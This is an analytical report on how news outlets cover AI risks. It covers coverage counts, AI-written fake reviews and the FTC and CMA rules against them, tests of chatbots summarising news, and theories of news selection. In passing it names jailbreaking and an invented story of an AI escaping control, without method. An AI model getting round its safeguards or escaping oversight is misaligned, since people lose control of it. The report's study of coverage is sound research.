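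The 2,484 articles in this category make up 31.1% of the American sample, but that figure doesn't show how many concerned weapons that could kill large numbers of people. If 2% of them did, that would be about 50 articles, or 0.6% of the sample. If 20% did, it would be about 500, or 6%. The best clue is a remark that left-leaning outlets carried "very few instances" of articles about AI advising terrorist groups on biological weapons. This suggests the lower figure, but it isn't a count. Some stories about weapons may also be in another category, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which covers dangerous capabilities as well as ordinary malfunctions.

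A finer count should be possible, because Allaham and colleagues report giving GPT-4o the repository's sub-categories, although they published totals only for the seven main categories. Rare subjects would need more careful checking, however. If 50 of the 7,983 American articles were really about such weapons and the model wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would add 79 false alarms. Someone would then have to read the roughly 130 flagged articles to find the real cases, which might take a day or two.

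The same broad categories complicate Allaham and colleagues' comparison of news and research. Malicious use appears in 71% of the documents that the MIT repository draws on, ranking third of the seven categories there and second in the news. Misinformation appears in 46% of the documents and ranks last, but it ranked fifth in the news. The researchers conclude that misinformation plays a larger role in the media than in research.

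The percentages can't be compared, because a paper that classifies AI risks tries to list them all, while a news article usually describes one or two. Ratios avoid part of this problem. Malicious use is mentioned about 1.5 times as often as misinformation in research documents and about 1.6 times as often in American news articles. By this measure, journalists give misinformation no more attention relative to malicious use than researchers do, although the ranks suggest otherwise.

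### The same stories under other headings

Earlier that year, the same group had published a broader count, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). They used similar methods on outlets in 27 countries over the same period and identified 16,312 articles that reported harm. For this count, they adapted a list of risks drawn from government and company policies and added their own categories, including one for existential risk.

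Existential risks appeared in 6.7% of the North American articles and 7.2% of those worldwide, while societal risks appeared in 50.9% and 50.6%. Right-leaning outlets covered existential risks somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%). A share of about 7% is far lower than one would expect if talk of extinction dominated the news, as some critics complained. But a share of articles does not measure prominence, because a short item counts as much as a front-page investigation.

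The two studies' categories contain different things, so the 50.9% for societal harm is not evidence that such harm gets more coverage in North America than the 37.3% for socioeconomic harm suggests. The table shows how each study would probably classify six invented stories.

| Story | Six-country study | 27-country study |
|---|---|---|
| A company replaces its clerks with AI | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Societal |
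| A criminal uses a chatbot to defraud pensioners | Malicious actors and misuse | Societal |
| A chatbot explains how to make a pathogen | Malicious actors and misuse, or AI system safety | Content safety |
| A chatbot gets the facts of a news story wrong | Misinformation | Information (no share of articles published) |
| A data centre uses up a town's water | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Environmental |
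| An AI system escapes control and threatens humanity | AI system safety | Existential |

The larger study groups fraud and job losses together as societal risks, while the smaller one counts them separately. Instructions for making weapons are in the same "content safety" category as sexual deepfakes and hate speech. That category appeared in 7.6% of North American articles, so weapons instructions must have appeared in fewer, unless the model put many of those stories in other categories.

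The sorting in the 27-country study was also less reliable, with an F1 score of 0.60. The researchers therefore published shares of articles only for the six of their 12 categories in which the model had found at least 70% of the cases that people had labelled. The omitted categories include information risks, which covers false statements by AI, so the study has no dependable share for one of the most common everyday harms.

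The model did much better on the existential category, finding 95% of the cases that people had labelled existential. Three-quarters of its own existential labels were correct. This is reassuring because the published prompt defines existential threats as unequal access to AI, which is an obvious mistake. Either the mistake is only in the published version or the category's name was enough to guide the model.

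### Elite newspapers before ChatGPT

Human coders can't read as many articles as a language model, but they can draw finer distinctions. For *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), three graduate students coded 208 articles mainly about AI from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. The articles appeared between July 2021 and June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release.

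The most common complaint, that AI did not work well enough, came up in 53% of the articles. Bias or inequality came up in 25%, crime, war and security together in 10%, and fake news and deepfakes in 9%. Only five articles mentioned massive job losses, and "a few" mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. This count, too, puts petty crime and war in the same category, so catastrophic misuse must have come up in less than 10% of the articles.

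The scholars whom Chubb and colleagues interviewed in 2020 complained that stories of superintelligence pushed aside stories about what AI can currently do. But in the three newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues studied, 90% of the articles focused on the present and the word "superintelligence" hardly appeared. The scholars may have been thinking of films, television or tabloids, and Vicsek and colleagues chose a year when AI coverage was in a lull.

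An article's tone depended heavily on its sources. Benefits dominated in 71% of articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, but in 12% of those that quoted no such people. Overall, coverage was slightly more favourable than critical, which fits a review of 30 earlier studies described in the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*.

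*Artificial intelligence in the public debate* found a different pattern in six Spanish newspapers from December 2022 to November 2023. The risks that got the most coverage were those "to civilisation and humanity" and those to individuals. The pause letter and the statement on extinction both appeared in that period, which may explain part of the result. The categories also describe who or what is in danger, and harm to civilisation can be much less severe than extinction. Still, the Spanish result is a reason not to assume that the figure of about 7% holds for every country and year.

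### Counts for 2025 and 2026

The largest samples end in autumn 2024, and later counts are less precise about kinds of risk. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, searched 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles for ones containing at least one AI term and one risk term. Such articles rose from 0.31% of the newspaper's output in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025.

The 2025 figure overstates how much of the newspaper was about AI risk. Words such as "fear" and "crisis" are common in financial news, and an article can use them without linking them to AI. Shen used software to group the articles into 18 topics by words that tend to occur together, then read 20 typical articles from each. Shen dropped the four topics in which no more than three of the 20 articles discussed a harm from AI, and kept any in which at least five did.

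Shen then matched the remaining topics to the seven MIT categories. Socioeconomic and environmental harm reached the highest peaks. Its largest, in 2024 and 2025, came from stories about how much electricity and water data centres use and how few permanent jobs they create. The latest peaks for malicious use came from stories about drones in Ukraine and about "jailbreaking" (getting round a model's safeguards). Jailbreaking could help someone prepare a biological attack, but neither subject is the same as one.

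AI system safety, the category that includes loss of control, received no weight. Shen's sample of Wall Street Journal articles does include one about an AI pioneer's fear of human extinction, but with only 18 topics for ten years of news, a subject has to be fairly common to show up in the results.

Sanchis (2026) analysed 6,006 articles published by 500 outlets between January and June 2026 for *Perceptions of AI*, a report for CARMA, a company that measures media coverage for businesses. Risks made up 33% of all mentions of AI's risks and opportunities, up from 28% in 2025. The leading risk in 2025 was AI that operates beyond meaningful human oversight, which is close to loss of control, but cybercrime, misinformation, autonomous weapons and surveillance overtook it in the first half of 2026.

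If the report is right, coverage moved away from loss of control and towards both everyday harms and weapons. But the weapons were mostly military. Stories about AI in defence surged after war broke out between the United States and Iran, and an army using an autonomous drone has little in common with a lone attacker using a chatbot to make a pathogen. Cybercrime is just as broad a label, since it covers both a stolen password and an attack on a power grid.

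The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) sorted 498 articles about AI in Danish companies by tone and rated 47% of them positive. It did not sort them by kind of risk, so it cannot show how much coverage each kind gets. Its counts also do not cover the warnings of September 2026.

### Fake reviews and AI in journalism

None of these studies has a category for fake reviews. Stories about them would be spread across fraud, deception and misinformation, so they can't be counted from the published totals. Stories about AI in journalism are almost as hard to count. Tobitt (2025), in *Study claims 9% of US newspaper articles at least partly AI generated*, reports a figure for how journalists produce articles, not how often they write about AI in newsrooms.

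The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from the hand-coded sample in the 27-country study. Two members of Allaham's team independently sorted a random sample of 1,060 summaries of harm into narrow categories, and they agreed almost every time. The weak F1 score doesn't apply to this result because people did the sorting, although GPT-4o wrote the summaries.

Five of the 1,060 summaries (0.5%) concerned harm to the media and journalism. Another 54 (5.1%) concerned false or low-quality AI output, which could include faulty news summaries. Violence and extremism accounted for 12 (1.1%). That category covers weapons development, AI in warfare and incitement to violence, so fewer than 12 were probably about biological or chemical weapons. Cyberattacks were in other categories, which don't separate large attacks from small ones. Existential risk accounted for 38 summaries (3.6%).

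The difference between five and 12 could easily be chance, so these figures can't show whether AI in journalism or AI-assisted weapons got more coverage. Both were marginal compared with economic harm and deception, which together accounted for 240 of the summaries, nearly a quarter of the sample.

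## How fake reviews and AI errors in journalism become news

Regulators in the United States and Britain can now fine companies heavily for fake reviews. Sellers faked reviews long before language models existed, and both the press coverage and the rules began as responses to fakes written by people. AI errors in journalism have a shorter history, and the journalists who report them have a stake in the subject.

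### How AI lowers the cost of a fake

Faking reviews used to take a lot of people. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) describes a market in which sellers recruit reviewers through Facebook and other platforms, offering free products or commissions for five-star reviews, while specialised websites coordinate individuals or bots on a larger scale.

Generating the text of a fake review now costs almost nothing. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) lists OpenAI's prices for its models in 2023 and 2024. The average review on Trustpilot, a large business-review site, is 33 words long. That is about 45 tokens, the word fragments OpenAI bills by. If each review also needed a 200-token instruction, a million reviews would have cost about $3,350 with GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 and about $57 with GPT-4o mini in July 2024.

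The overall cost of committing fraud did not fall nearly that much, because someone who posts fake reviews still needs accounts that look real, a way past the platform's filters and, on some sites, proof of purchase.

Readers can't be relied on to catch fake reviews. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked people to tell real product reviews from AI-written ones. Participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as chance. They were too suspicious of positive reviews and too ready to believe fake negative ones. Language models did no better, because they tended to accept most reviews as real. Meng and colleagues conclude that any site that does not verify purchases is open to automated fraud.

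### AI-written reviews and fake reviews

The British government's definition of a fake review, which Meng and colleagues quote, depends on whether the review reflects a genuine experience and whether its author means to mislead, not on how it was written. An AI-written review therefore isn't fake if a customer asked a chatbot to tidy up a real complaint about a broken kettle. A shop owner's cousin who praises a kettle he has never seen has posted a fake review even if he wrote it without AI.

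The best-known estimates of fake reviews don't separate those written by AI from those written by people. In 2023 the British government's business department found that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms was probably fake, and that most of the fakes were positive. Trustpilot reports removing about 6% of reviews as fake, and says its software finds about 82% of those. The 6% figure includes only the fakes the company catches, so it would rise if the filter improved, even if the number of fake reviews stayed the same.

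Some researchers use detectors, programs that classify text as human- or machine-written, to try to measure the share of reviews that AI wrote. Suppose AI wrote 3% of 10,000 reviews, and a detector catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 285 of the 300 AI-written reviews and 97 of the 9,700 that people wrote, so about a quarter of its 382 flags are wrong.

In general, let *p* be the share of reviews that AI wrote, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of human reviews that it wrongly flags. Then:

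share of flags that are wrong = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

The result depends heavily on how common AI-written reviews are. About two-thirds of the same detector's flags would be wrong if AI wrote 0.5% of reviews, compared with 4% if AI wrote 20%.

A researcher who only wants the total can correct for these errors by subtracting *f* from the share of reviews flagged and dividing the result by *s* − *f*. In the example, (3.82% − 1%) / (95% − 1%) gives the true figure of 3%. The correction works only if the researcher knows the detector's error rates on that kind of text. If the detector actually flags 2% of human-written reviews, the same 382 flags imply that AI wrote about 2% of the reviews. The correction also can't help a reporter identify a dishonest shop, because it doesn't show which flags are wrong.

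Even a perfect detector of AI text couldn't show whether a review was fraudulent, because real customers may use AI to help with their spelling. If half of the AI-written reviews in the example came from such customers, only about 143 of the 382 flagged reviews, or 37%, would be AI-written fakes.

### What happened on Trustpilot after new models came out

Lerman and colleagues avoided detectors. Trustpilot marks a review as verified when it has linked it to a confirmed transaction or experience, and the researchers reasoned that AI-written fakes would mostly be unverified. If a better or cheaper model leads to more fakes, unverified reviews should change just after the model's release, while verified ones should stay much the same.

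They started with 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024 and kept the 2.8 million that people had posted within seven days before or after one of ten dates on which OpenAI had cut prices or released a model. They then used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (unverified after − unverified before) − (verified after − verified before)

The second bracket removes anything that affected all reviews that week, such as a holiday.

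The average unverified rating fell by 0.017 stars relative to verified ones. The share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points, or about one extra per 300 reviews, and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points. New models, not price cuts, accounted for the change. The researchers also found short bursts of reviews after new models came out.

They suggest that firms were using AI to attack their rivals more than to praise themselves. This is plausible and fits Meng and colleagues' finding that readers are bad at spotting fake complaints. But Lerman and colleagues point out that Trustpilot's filters may simply be better at removing self-praise. A new model might also have encouraged dissatisfied customers to write complaints they would otherwise not have bothered with, producing the same pattern without any fraud.

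The researchers expected AI to make reviews more alike, but one of their checks found no significant change in similarity, which gives some reason for doubt. Still, the study is evidence that new models affect reviews. The researchers regard the effect as a lower bound because they could not see reviews Trustpilot had already removed. They could not estimate how many reviews AI writes in total.

Fake reviews can lead buyers to waste time or make a worse purchase, but the harm to honest sellers can be more serious, especially if they have few reviews. If a competitor posts three one-star fakes about a business with 20 reviews and an average of 4.2 stars, its average drops to about 3.8. The same three fakes would barely change the average of a business with 2,000 reviews. Lerman and colleagues found a strong effect among firms with the fewest reviews, but also among those with the most.

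No one has a good figure for the total cost. The British government has estimated that misleading endorsements and hidden fees together cost consumers more than £2.2 billion a year, but it did not separate the two or estimate how much of the total involves AI.

### From complaint to rule in the United States

In April 2024 News 6, a television station in Orlando, Florida, reported on a suspicious run of praise for a car business in *Are those online 5-star reviews too good to be true?* (2024). Its source was Kay Dean, a former federal investigator who had spent six years tracking reviews on Google and Yelp and had contacted the station herself. The story was about a local company, and viewers could look up the reviews.

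By then the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, had almost finished a national rule on fake reviews. It had published its first notice on 8 November 2022 (FTC, 2024), three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot boom cannot have prompted the rule. The notice drew 42 comments, most of them supportive. A full proposal followed in July 2023 and drew 100 more.

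At hearings in early 2024, a trade association for online advertisers argued that the rule would cost businesses more than the FTC thought. Its evidence was two small surveys of its members, one with 18 responses. The presiding judge found this evidence too weak to show what the costs would be.

The FTC used journalists' work as evidence for its rule on fake reviews. The law required the agency to show that fake reviews were common, so it cited court cases, data from review platforms and academics, the experience of foreign regulators, and figures from investigative journalists. It also cited reporting on AI tools that made fake reviews easier to write. For a related practice, in which sellers move reviews from one product to a different one, it relied on a single earlier case and numerous news articles. It later dropped that part of the rule, though the evidence may not have been the reason.

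The FTC also had a legal reason to write a formal rule, unrelated to news coverage. A Supreme Court decision, *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, had taken away the agency's main way of recovering money for cheated consumers. The rule gave it a quicker route to refunds and allowed it to seek fines.

The FTC (2024) announced the final rule that August after a 5–0 vote, and named "AI-generated fake reviews" as an example of what businesses may not create, buy or sell. The rule covers reviews that misrepresent the reviewer or the experience, so it doesn't ban real customers from using AI to write about their actual experience. It also bans paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, some undisclosed reviews by company insiders, and using threats to suppress criticism.

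### Enforcement since 2024

The rule took effect in October 2024, but little happened in public until December 2025, when the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies it did not name. JD Supra's *Early Reviews Are In* reports that the FTC drew on consumer complaints and information from the companies themselves, and threatened fines of up to $53,088 per violation.

The first named cases followed in spring 2026. According to National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026), the FTC accused the makers of TruHeight, a supplement that supposedly makes children taller, of rewarding customers for five-star reviews and having employees post fake ones. In May the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, they accused the company of inventing local repair firms with nearby addresses and phone numbers, although it employed no technicians.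 Its owner, staff and their relatives allegedly praised these firms online, using photographs of real people, and the company allegedly bought more fake reviews from others.

The largest sum was the $100 million that the fashion retailer Shein agreed to pay in November. *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that the FTC accused the company of misleading shoppers about reviews, delivery times and the origin of its cotton. Only part of the sum can therefore reflect the reviews. Shein did not admit liability.

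The reported allegations in all of these cases concern employees, relatives, rewards and suppressed criticism. None depends on AI, so it is a mistake to cite these cases as examples of AI harm. But they do not prove that AI-written fakes are rare. An employee can testify about a manager's instructions, and a payment to a reviewer leaves a record, whereas a shop owner who generates 50 reviews alone leaves investigators much less to find.

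The FTC brought a case about AI-written reviews and later reversed it. Rytr sold a writing assistant that included a tool for reviews and testimonials. In September 2024 the FTC accused it of giving people the means to deceive and of offering an unfair service. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the agency said some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews and that the tool's "likely only use" was to produce fakes. Rytr settled that December and agreed to stop offering the service. The case rested on the older general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, not on the new rule.

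Two Republican commissioners had dissented. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, was chairman when the agency cancelled the settlement in December 2025, after the Trump administration told it to review past orders that burdened AI. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* also gives a legal reason. A company that supplies a tool breaks the law if the tool is inherently deceptive, or if the company knows or has reason to know that a customer will use it to deceive. The original complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false review written with Rytr, and it acknowledged that an honest customer could use the tool for a first draft. Ferguson argued that the theory used against Rytr would also make the makers of pencils and printers guilty.

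The comparison with pencils is weak. No one could have bought tens of thousands of products in a month, so Rytr had reason to wonder what those subscribers were doing. But the objection about evidence is strong, because the FTC could have looked for the published reviews and apparently did not present any. An official quoted in the FTC's press release said the agency was now "targeting fraud and tangible consumer harm". The rule still applies to businesses that post AI-written fake reviews, but the agency gave up a way to reach the companies that supply the software.

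### The British ban

Britain's ban on fake reviews took effect on 6 April 2025, as part of a wider consumer law that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces. The CMA can decide cases itself and fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. It began by sending 54 advisory letters in July 2025. TLT's *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews* dates the CMA's first formal cases under the new law to March 2026. By then, Amazon and Google had given undertakings under the previous law.

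These cases, too, are mostly about people. The law firm BCLP says the CMA is investigating whether the funeral company Dignity asked its staff to write positive reviews, and whether Pasta Evangelists offered customers undisclosed discounts for five-star reviews. The other three investigations concern Autotrader, Just Eat and Feefo, which collects reviews for other businesses.

All five were still open in October, when *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reviewed the CMA's first 18 months with its new powers. By then the CMA had settled seven of the eight online pricing cases it opened in November 2025. Those cases began four months before the other five, and a hidden fee is also easier to prove than a false opinion, because an official can see it at the checkout.

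### Testing chatbots on the news

Most AI errors in the news are accidents, unlike fake reviews, which are deliberate fraud. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the assistants news questions in 14 languages. Their journalists graded about 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion.

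The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Many news stories led with that number, which is easy to misread as the share of answers that were false. Sourcing was the most common problem, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31% of answers. Major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated facts, appeared in 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, mainly because of its sourcing.

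The broadcasters told the assistants to use the broadcasters' own reporting where possible, so the test measures how well an assistant handles a particular outlet's work. Most people don't ask about the news this way. The graders were not neutral either, since they worked for the organisations whose reporting the assistants were summarising.

The 45% figure is also a poor guide to how often assistants go wrong now, because developers have replaced the models several times since the test. In a similar test a few months earlier, the BBC found significant problems in 51% of answers, compared with 37% of the answers it graded in this one.

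### Invented books and machine-written news sites

On 18 May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list in which ten of the 15 books did not exist. The list credited the invented books to real authors, including Isabel Allende and Andy Weir. Readers noticed and posted pictures of the page. Within two days the freelance writer admitted to the technology site 404 Media that he had used AI and failed to check the results. A syndication company had supplied the list as part of a ready-made supplement, which the Philadelphia Inquirer had also carried.

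Few readers, if any, are likely to have suffered more than a wasted trip to a bookshop, but news organisations around the world covered the mistake. Anyone could confirm it with a quick search. It was funny, and it embarrassed a well-known newspaper that had recently lost about a fifth of its staff. AI produced the false titles, but the list reached readers because no one between the writer and the printing press checked it.

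Some websites publish AI text with hardly any human involvement. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, had found 49 such sites by May 2023, 1,271 by May 2025 and more than 2,000 by October 2025. It lists a site only if the site publishes a substantial amount of AI-written content with little human oversight, doesn't disclose this and looks like the work of human journalists. The total also depends on how hard NewsGuard looks for these sites. It doesn't measure readership, and many of the sites may have almost no readers.

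Ordinary newspapers also use AI. Tobitt reported on researchers who concluded that 9% of US newspaper articles were at least partly AI-generated. They used a detector, so the same arithmetic applies as for reviews. If the detector catches 95% of such articles and wrongly flags 1% of the others, a flag rate of 9% implies a true share of about 8.5%. If it wrongly flags 5%, the true share is about 4.4%. AI-assisted articles also don't necessarily contain mistakes.

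### Lost readers

Publishers' more direct complaint is that people who get an answer from AI no longer visit the site that supplied it. The Pew Research Center examined the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits and on a link inside the summary in 1%. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

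This comparison does not prove that the summaries halved clicks, because Google tends to show them for questions with short answers, and people may click less after those searches anyway. Pew's figures also cover all websites, not only news. In January 2026 the Reuters Institute published figures from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that visits to news sites from Google search had fallen by about a third in a year. AI summaries spread during that year, but Google also changed its rankings, and many people were getting more of their news from video and social media.

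Lost traffic harms publishers first. It also harms the public if newspapers close or cut reporters as a result, but that harm would take longer to show up.

### Trust in AI and trust in the news

Many Americans distrust information from AI. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,036 American adults in July and August. Only 9% were extremely or very confident that information from AI is reliable and factual, while 49% had little or no confidence in it. One in five thought it was easy to check whether such information is accurate. But 46% expected AI to make complicated information easier to understand.

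The same poll found falling trust in other sources. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Americans with a good deal of trust in federal information on health care fell from 26% to 16%, and the share who trusted federal information on jobs and unemployment fell from 25% to 15%. A new administration took office in that period, which is a more obvious explanation than chatbots. AI could have added to a general feeling that nothing is reliable, but a poll like this cannot separate its effect from that of the change in government.

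Americans' trust in the news was falling long before ChatGPT was released. The polling company Gallup found that 72% had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media in 1976. By September 2022, two months before the release, the figure was 34%, and in 2025 it was 28%. That six-point fall over three years was slower than the 11-point fall over the previous four. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, based on surveys in 48 countries, shows no fall since 2022. About 40% of people said they trusted most news most of the time, for the third year in a row.

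AI has probably not yet affected overall trust in the news much, though it may later. Only 7% of people in the Reuters Institute's surveys used chatbots for news each week, though 15% of those under 25 did. Many respondents expected AI to make news less trustworthy.

Experiments can isolate the effect better than polls. When Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon showed Americans news articles labelled as AI-generated, people trusted the source less, even though they did not rate the articles as less accurate or fair. An outlet that discloses its use of AI may therefore lose trust even if it has made no mistakes, which gives newsrooms a reason not to disclose it.

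### Why these stories are easy to report

Both subjects suit the way reporters work. Dean could point the Orlando station to a nearby business and to reviews that anyone could read. In the Premium Home Service case, a reporter could get the whole story from a public court filing, call the officials who had brought the case, and look for a customer who had paid for a repair that never came. Editors already favour recent stories that are close to their audience, and stories on these subjects need little specialist knowledge.

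Chatbots' mistakes are even easier to report, because a journalist can produce one at her desk. She asks about last week's news, compares the answer with the original report and takes a screenshot. The broadcasters' test did this on a larger scale and gave each of the 22 participants a story with results from its own country. The journalist usually has no regulator to call, but the company behind the chatbot must either correct the mistake or explain it.

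This ease also affects which cases the public hears about. A fraud ring that pays its reviewers leaves messages and receipts, and anyone can check whether a made-up book exists. A single seller who writes a convincing fake review leaves no obvious evidence, and readers may never think to check a subtly misleading news summary. Published examples therefore probably over-represent crude fraud and absurd mistakes, which makes them a poor sample for estimating how common fake reviews or AI errors in journalism are.

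### The press's own interest

News organisations also have money at stake. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train models. Five months later News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, agreed to license its articles to OpenAI. The BBC threatened to sue Perplexity in June 2025, four months before it helped publish the test of four assistants, including Perplexity. A publisher suing an AI company gains if readers think AI companies are careless with its work, while one that licenses its archive to them may have a reason to cover them less critically.

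However, a motive is not evidence of bias. In a 2000 study, Martin Gilens and Craig Hertzman found that American newspapers covered a plan to relax limits on television station ownership more favourably when their parent companies stood to gain from it. This suggests that owners' interests can affect the tone of coverage, but it does not show that newspapers give more space to harms they suffer themselves.

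In the only relevant count for AI, harm to the media and journalism made up just 0.5% of the sample that Allaham's team sorted by hand, less than one would expect if newsrooms were preoccupied with their own troubles. But the sample ends in October 2024, before most of the loss in search traffic, and the team may have put stories about copyright in other categories. The count also doesn't measure how prominently editors ran these stories.

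Researchers could test the suspicion much as Lerman and colleagues tested reviews. They could compare an outlet's stories about AI errors before and after it signs a licensing deal or files a lawsuit, then compare that change with the change at similar outlets that did neither. They would also need to record how many errors the assistants were making at the time, because an outlet that reports more errors may simply have found more. Until someone does this, the claim that AI errors get special treatment rests on motive and a few conspicuous examples such as the reading list, which would have been a good story even for a newspaper with no stake in AI.

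## Why catastrophic misuse is harder to report

Journalists can easily catch a chatbot making a mistake, but they can't safely test whether it would help someone make a pathogen. This is a reason to expect less coverage of catastrophic misuse. But we might also expect more, because the subject is frightening, involves famous companies and could mean enormous numbers of deaths. Research on how editors choose stories helps to weigh these reasons.

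### What editors look for

Galtung and Ruge (1965) gave the classic account of news values in *The Structure of Foreign News*. They listed 12 factors that make an event more likely to become news. For example, it helps if the event is big, unexpected, negative and easy to interpret, if it happens somewhere culturally close, or if a reporter can describe it as the act of particular people. Powerful people and countries get more coverage, and a subject already in the news tends to stay there.

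"The Structure of Foreign News" (Galtung and Ruge, 1965) lists factors that make an event more likely to be reported. The one that matters most here is frequency, the time an event takes to unfold. A murder happens between two issues of a daily newspaper, so the next issue can report it. A dam takes years to build, so newspapers ignore the construction and report the opening ceremony. The danger of an AI-assisted biological attack is more like the construction. It may grow a little with each new model, but there is no obvious day on which to report it.

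Galtung and Ruge suggested scoring each event from 0 to 12, with one point for each news factor it has. The higher the score, the more likely the event is to become news, and an event that is weak on one factor has to be strong on others. If the minimum score were six, an event could lack any one factor and still be reported. A warning without an event or a victim can therefore make the news, but it needs some other strength, such as a powerful company behind it.

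To test part of the theory, they coded 1,262 items about crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus from four Norwegian newspapers. They expected reports on culturally distant countries to mention leaders more often. In the Congo crisis, top Congolese leaders appeared in 47% of news items and top Belgian leaders in 15%. But they coded only published items, so they couldn't compare them with events the newspapers had ignored.

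Harcup and O'Neill (2016) worked under the same limitation when they revised their list of news values in *What is news?* They looked for ten values in 711 lead stories from ten British newspapers in November 2014. Bad news appeared in 62% of the stories, surprise in 49% and entertainment in 47%. Magnitude, which covers the number of people involved and the potential impact, came seventh at 23%.

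Editors could favor very large stories and magnitude could still rank low, because few of the events they hear about are enormous. A newspaper might receive 1,000 possible stories, 50 of them about something very large, and print 100, including 23 of the large ones. A large story would then have a 46% chance of being printed, compared with about 8% for any other story, but magnitude would appear in only 23% of the printed stories. Researchers would have to see the rejected stories to learn how much each news value affects selection.

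### Two stories scored against one list

Harcup and O'Neill ended with a new list of 15 values. The table applies them to two invented stories. In the first, 12 customers sue a local kitchen fitter who took deposits and never did the work. A chatbot wrote his five-star reviews, and one still includes its opening line, "Certainly, here is an enthusiastic review". In the second, a large AI company reports that its new model might help a novice make a biological weapon, and that it has added safeguards. The last column gives the scores for an attack itself, in which someone uses AI to make a pathogen and starts an outbreak.

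| News value | Fake reviews | Biological warning | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity | No | No | No |
| Bad news | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conflict | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Surprise | No | Yes | Yes |
| Audio-visuals | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shareability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Entertainment | Yes | No | No |
| Drama | Yes | No | Yes |
| Follow-up | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The power elite | No | Yes | Yes |
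| Relevance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Magnitude | No | Yes | Yes |
| Celebrity | No | No | No |
| Good news | No | No | No |
| News organisation's agenda | No | No | No |
| Total | 8 | 8 | 10 |

These scores are judgement calls, and another scorer might differ by a point or two. The first two stories tie for different reasons. The warning has size, surprise and a powerful company. Fear is not scored as a separate value, but it helps the warning count as bad news and makes people likely to share it. The fake-review story has pictures, a joke and a court case. Both stories contain conflict, between worried and sceptical experts in the warning and between customers and a builder in the fake-review story. The fake-review story will also stay newsworthy for longer, because each new lawsuit brings new victims, while a company's warnings become less surprising as it repeats them.

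A yes-or-no score doesn't show how strongly a story meets a criterion. The warning and the attack each get one point for bad news, although the warning is about a possibility and the attack causes deaths. An attack would dominate the news for weeks, so nothing in the list suggests that editors undervalue catastrophes themselves. They are more likely to neglect the years before one, when attention could still help to prevent it.

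### Why some risks get louder

In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) asked why dangers that experts consider minor sometimes provoke a huge public reaction. In their account, information about a risk passes through "stations", including scientists, government agencies, journalists, campaigners and friends, each of which can strengthen or weaken the signal. The signal tends to get stronger when there is a lot of information about the risk, experts argue about it, someone dramatises it, or it calls up a strong image such as a mushroom cloud. The public reaction can then have further effects. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which probably killed nobody, regulators tightened their rules and reactors around the world ran less.

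An event also matters for what it seems to reveal, which Kasperson and colleagues call its signal value. A small accident in a genetics laboratory can cause wider alarm than a train crash that kills many people, because everyone understands trains but people may conclude that nobody is in control of the laboratory. By this reasoning, a failed AI-assisted attack that hurt no one could get more coverage than a large fraud. Resignations "in conscience", such as Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September 2026, also have high signal value because they suggest that managers are hiding something.

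The framework also describes the opposite process, in which familiar dangers such as smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt get too little concern. Kasperson and colleagues write that the media give disproportionate coverage to rare or dramatic risks. This counts against the complaint that everyday AI harms draw attention away from catastrophic ones. However, the research they cite on media coverage was about causes of death, so it dealt with hazards that had already killed people.

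James Hutton Institute's *It was titanic* raises the long-standing objection that the framework's users often leave unclear whether coverage has intensified or the risk itself has grown. Kasperson and colleagues reject the idea of a "true" risk that society distorts. Their framework can help explain why one danger gets more attention than another, but it can't show that the attention is excessive, which requires an estimate of expected harm.

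### What is publicly known about the danger

Reporters have plenty of public material to work with. Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI systems can provide expert-level help with some laboratory work relevant to biological weapons, though it is unclear how far practical obstacles still stop an attacker. They also report that nobody yet knows whether AI will help hackers or defenders more.

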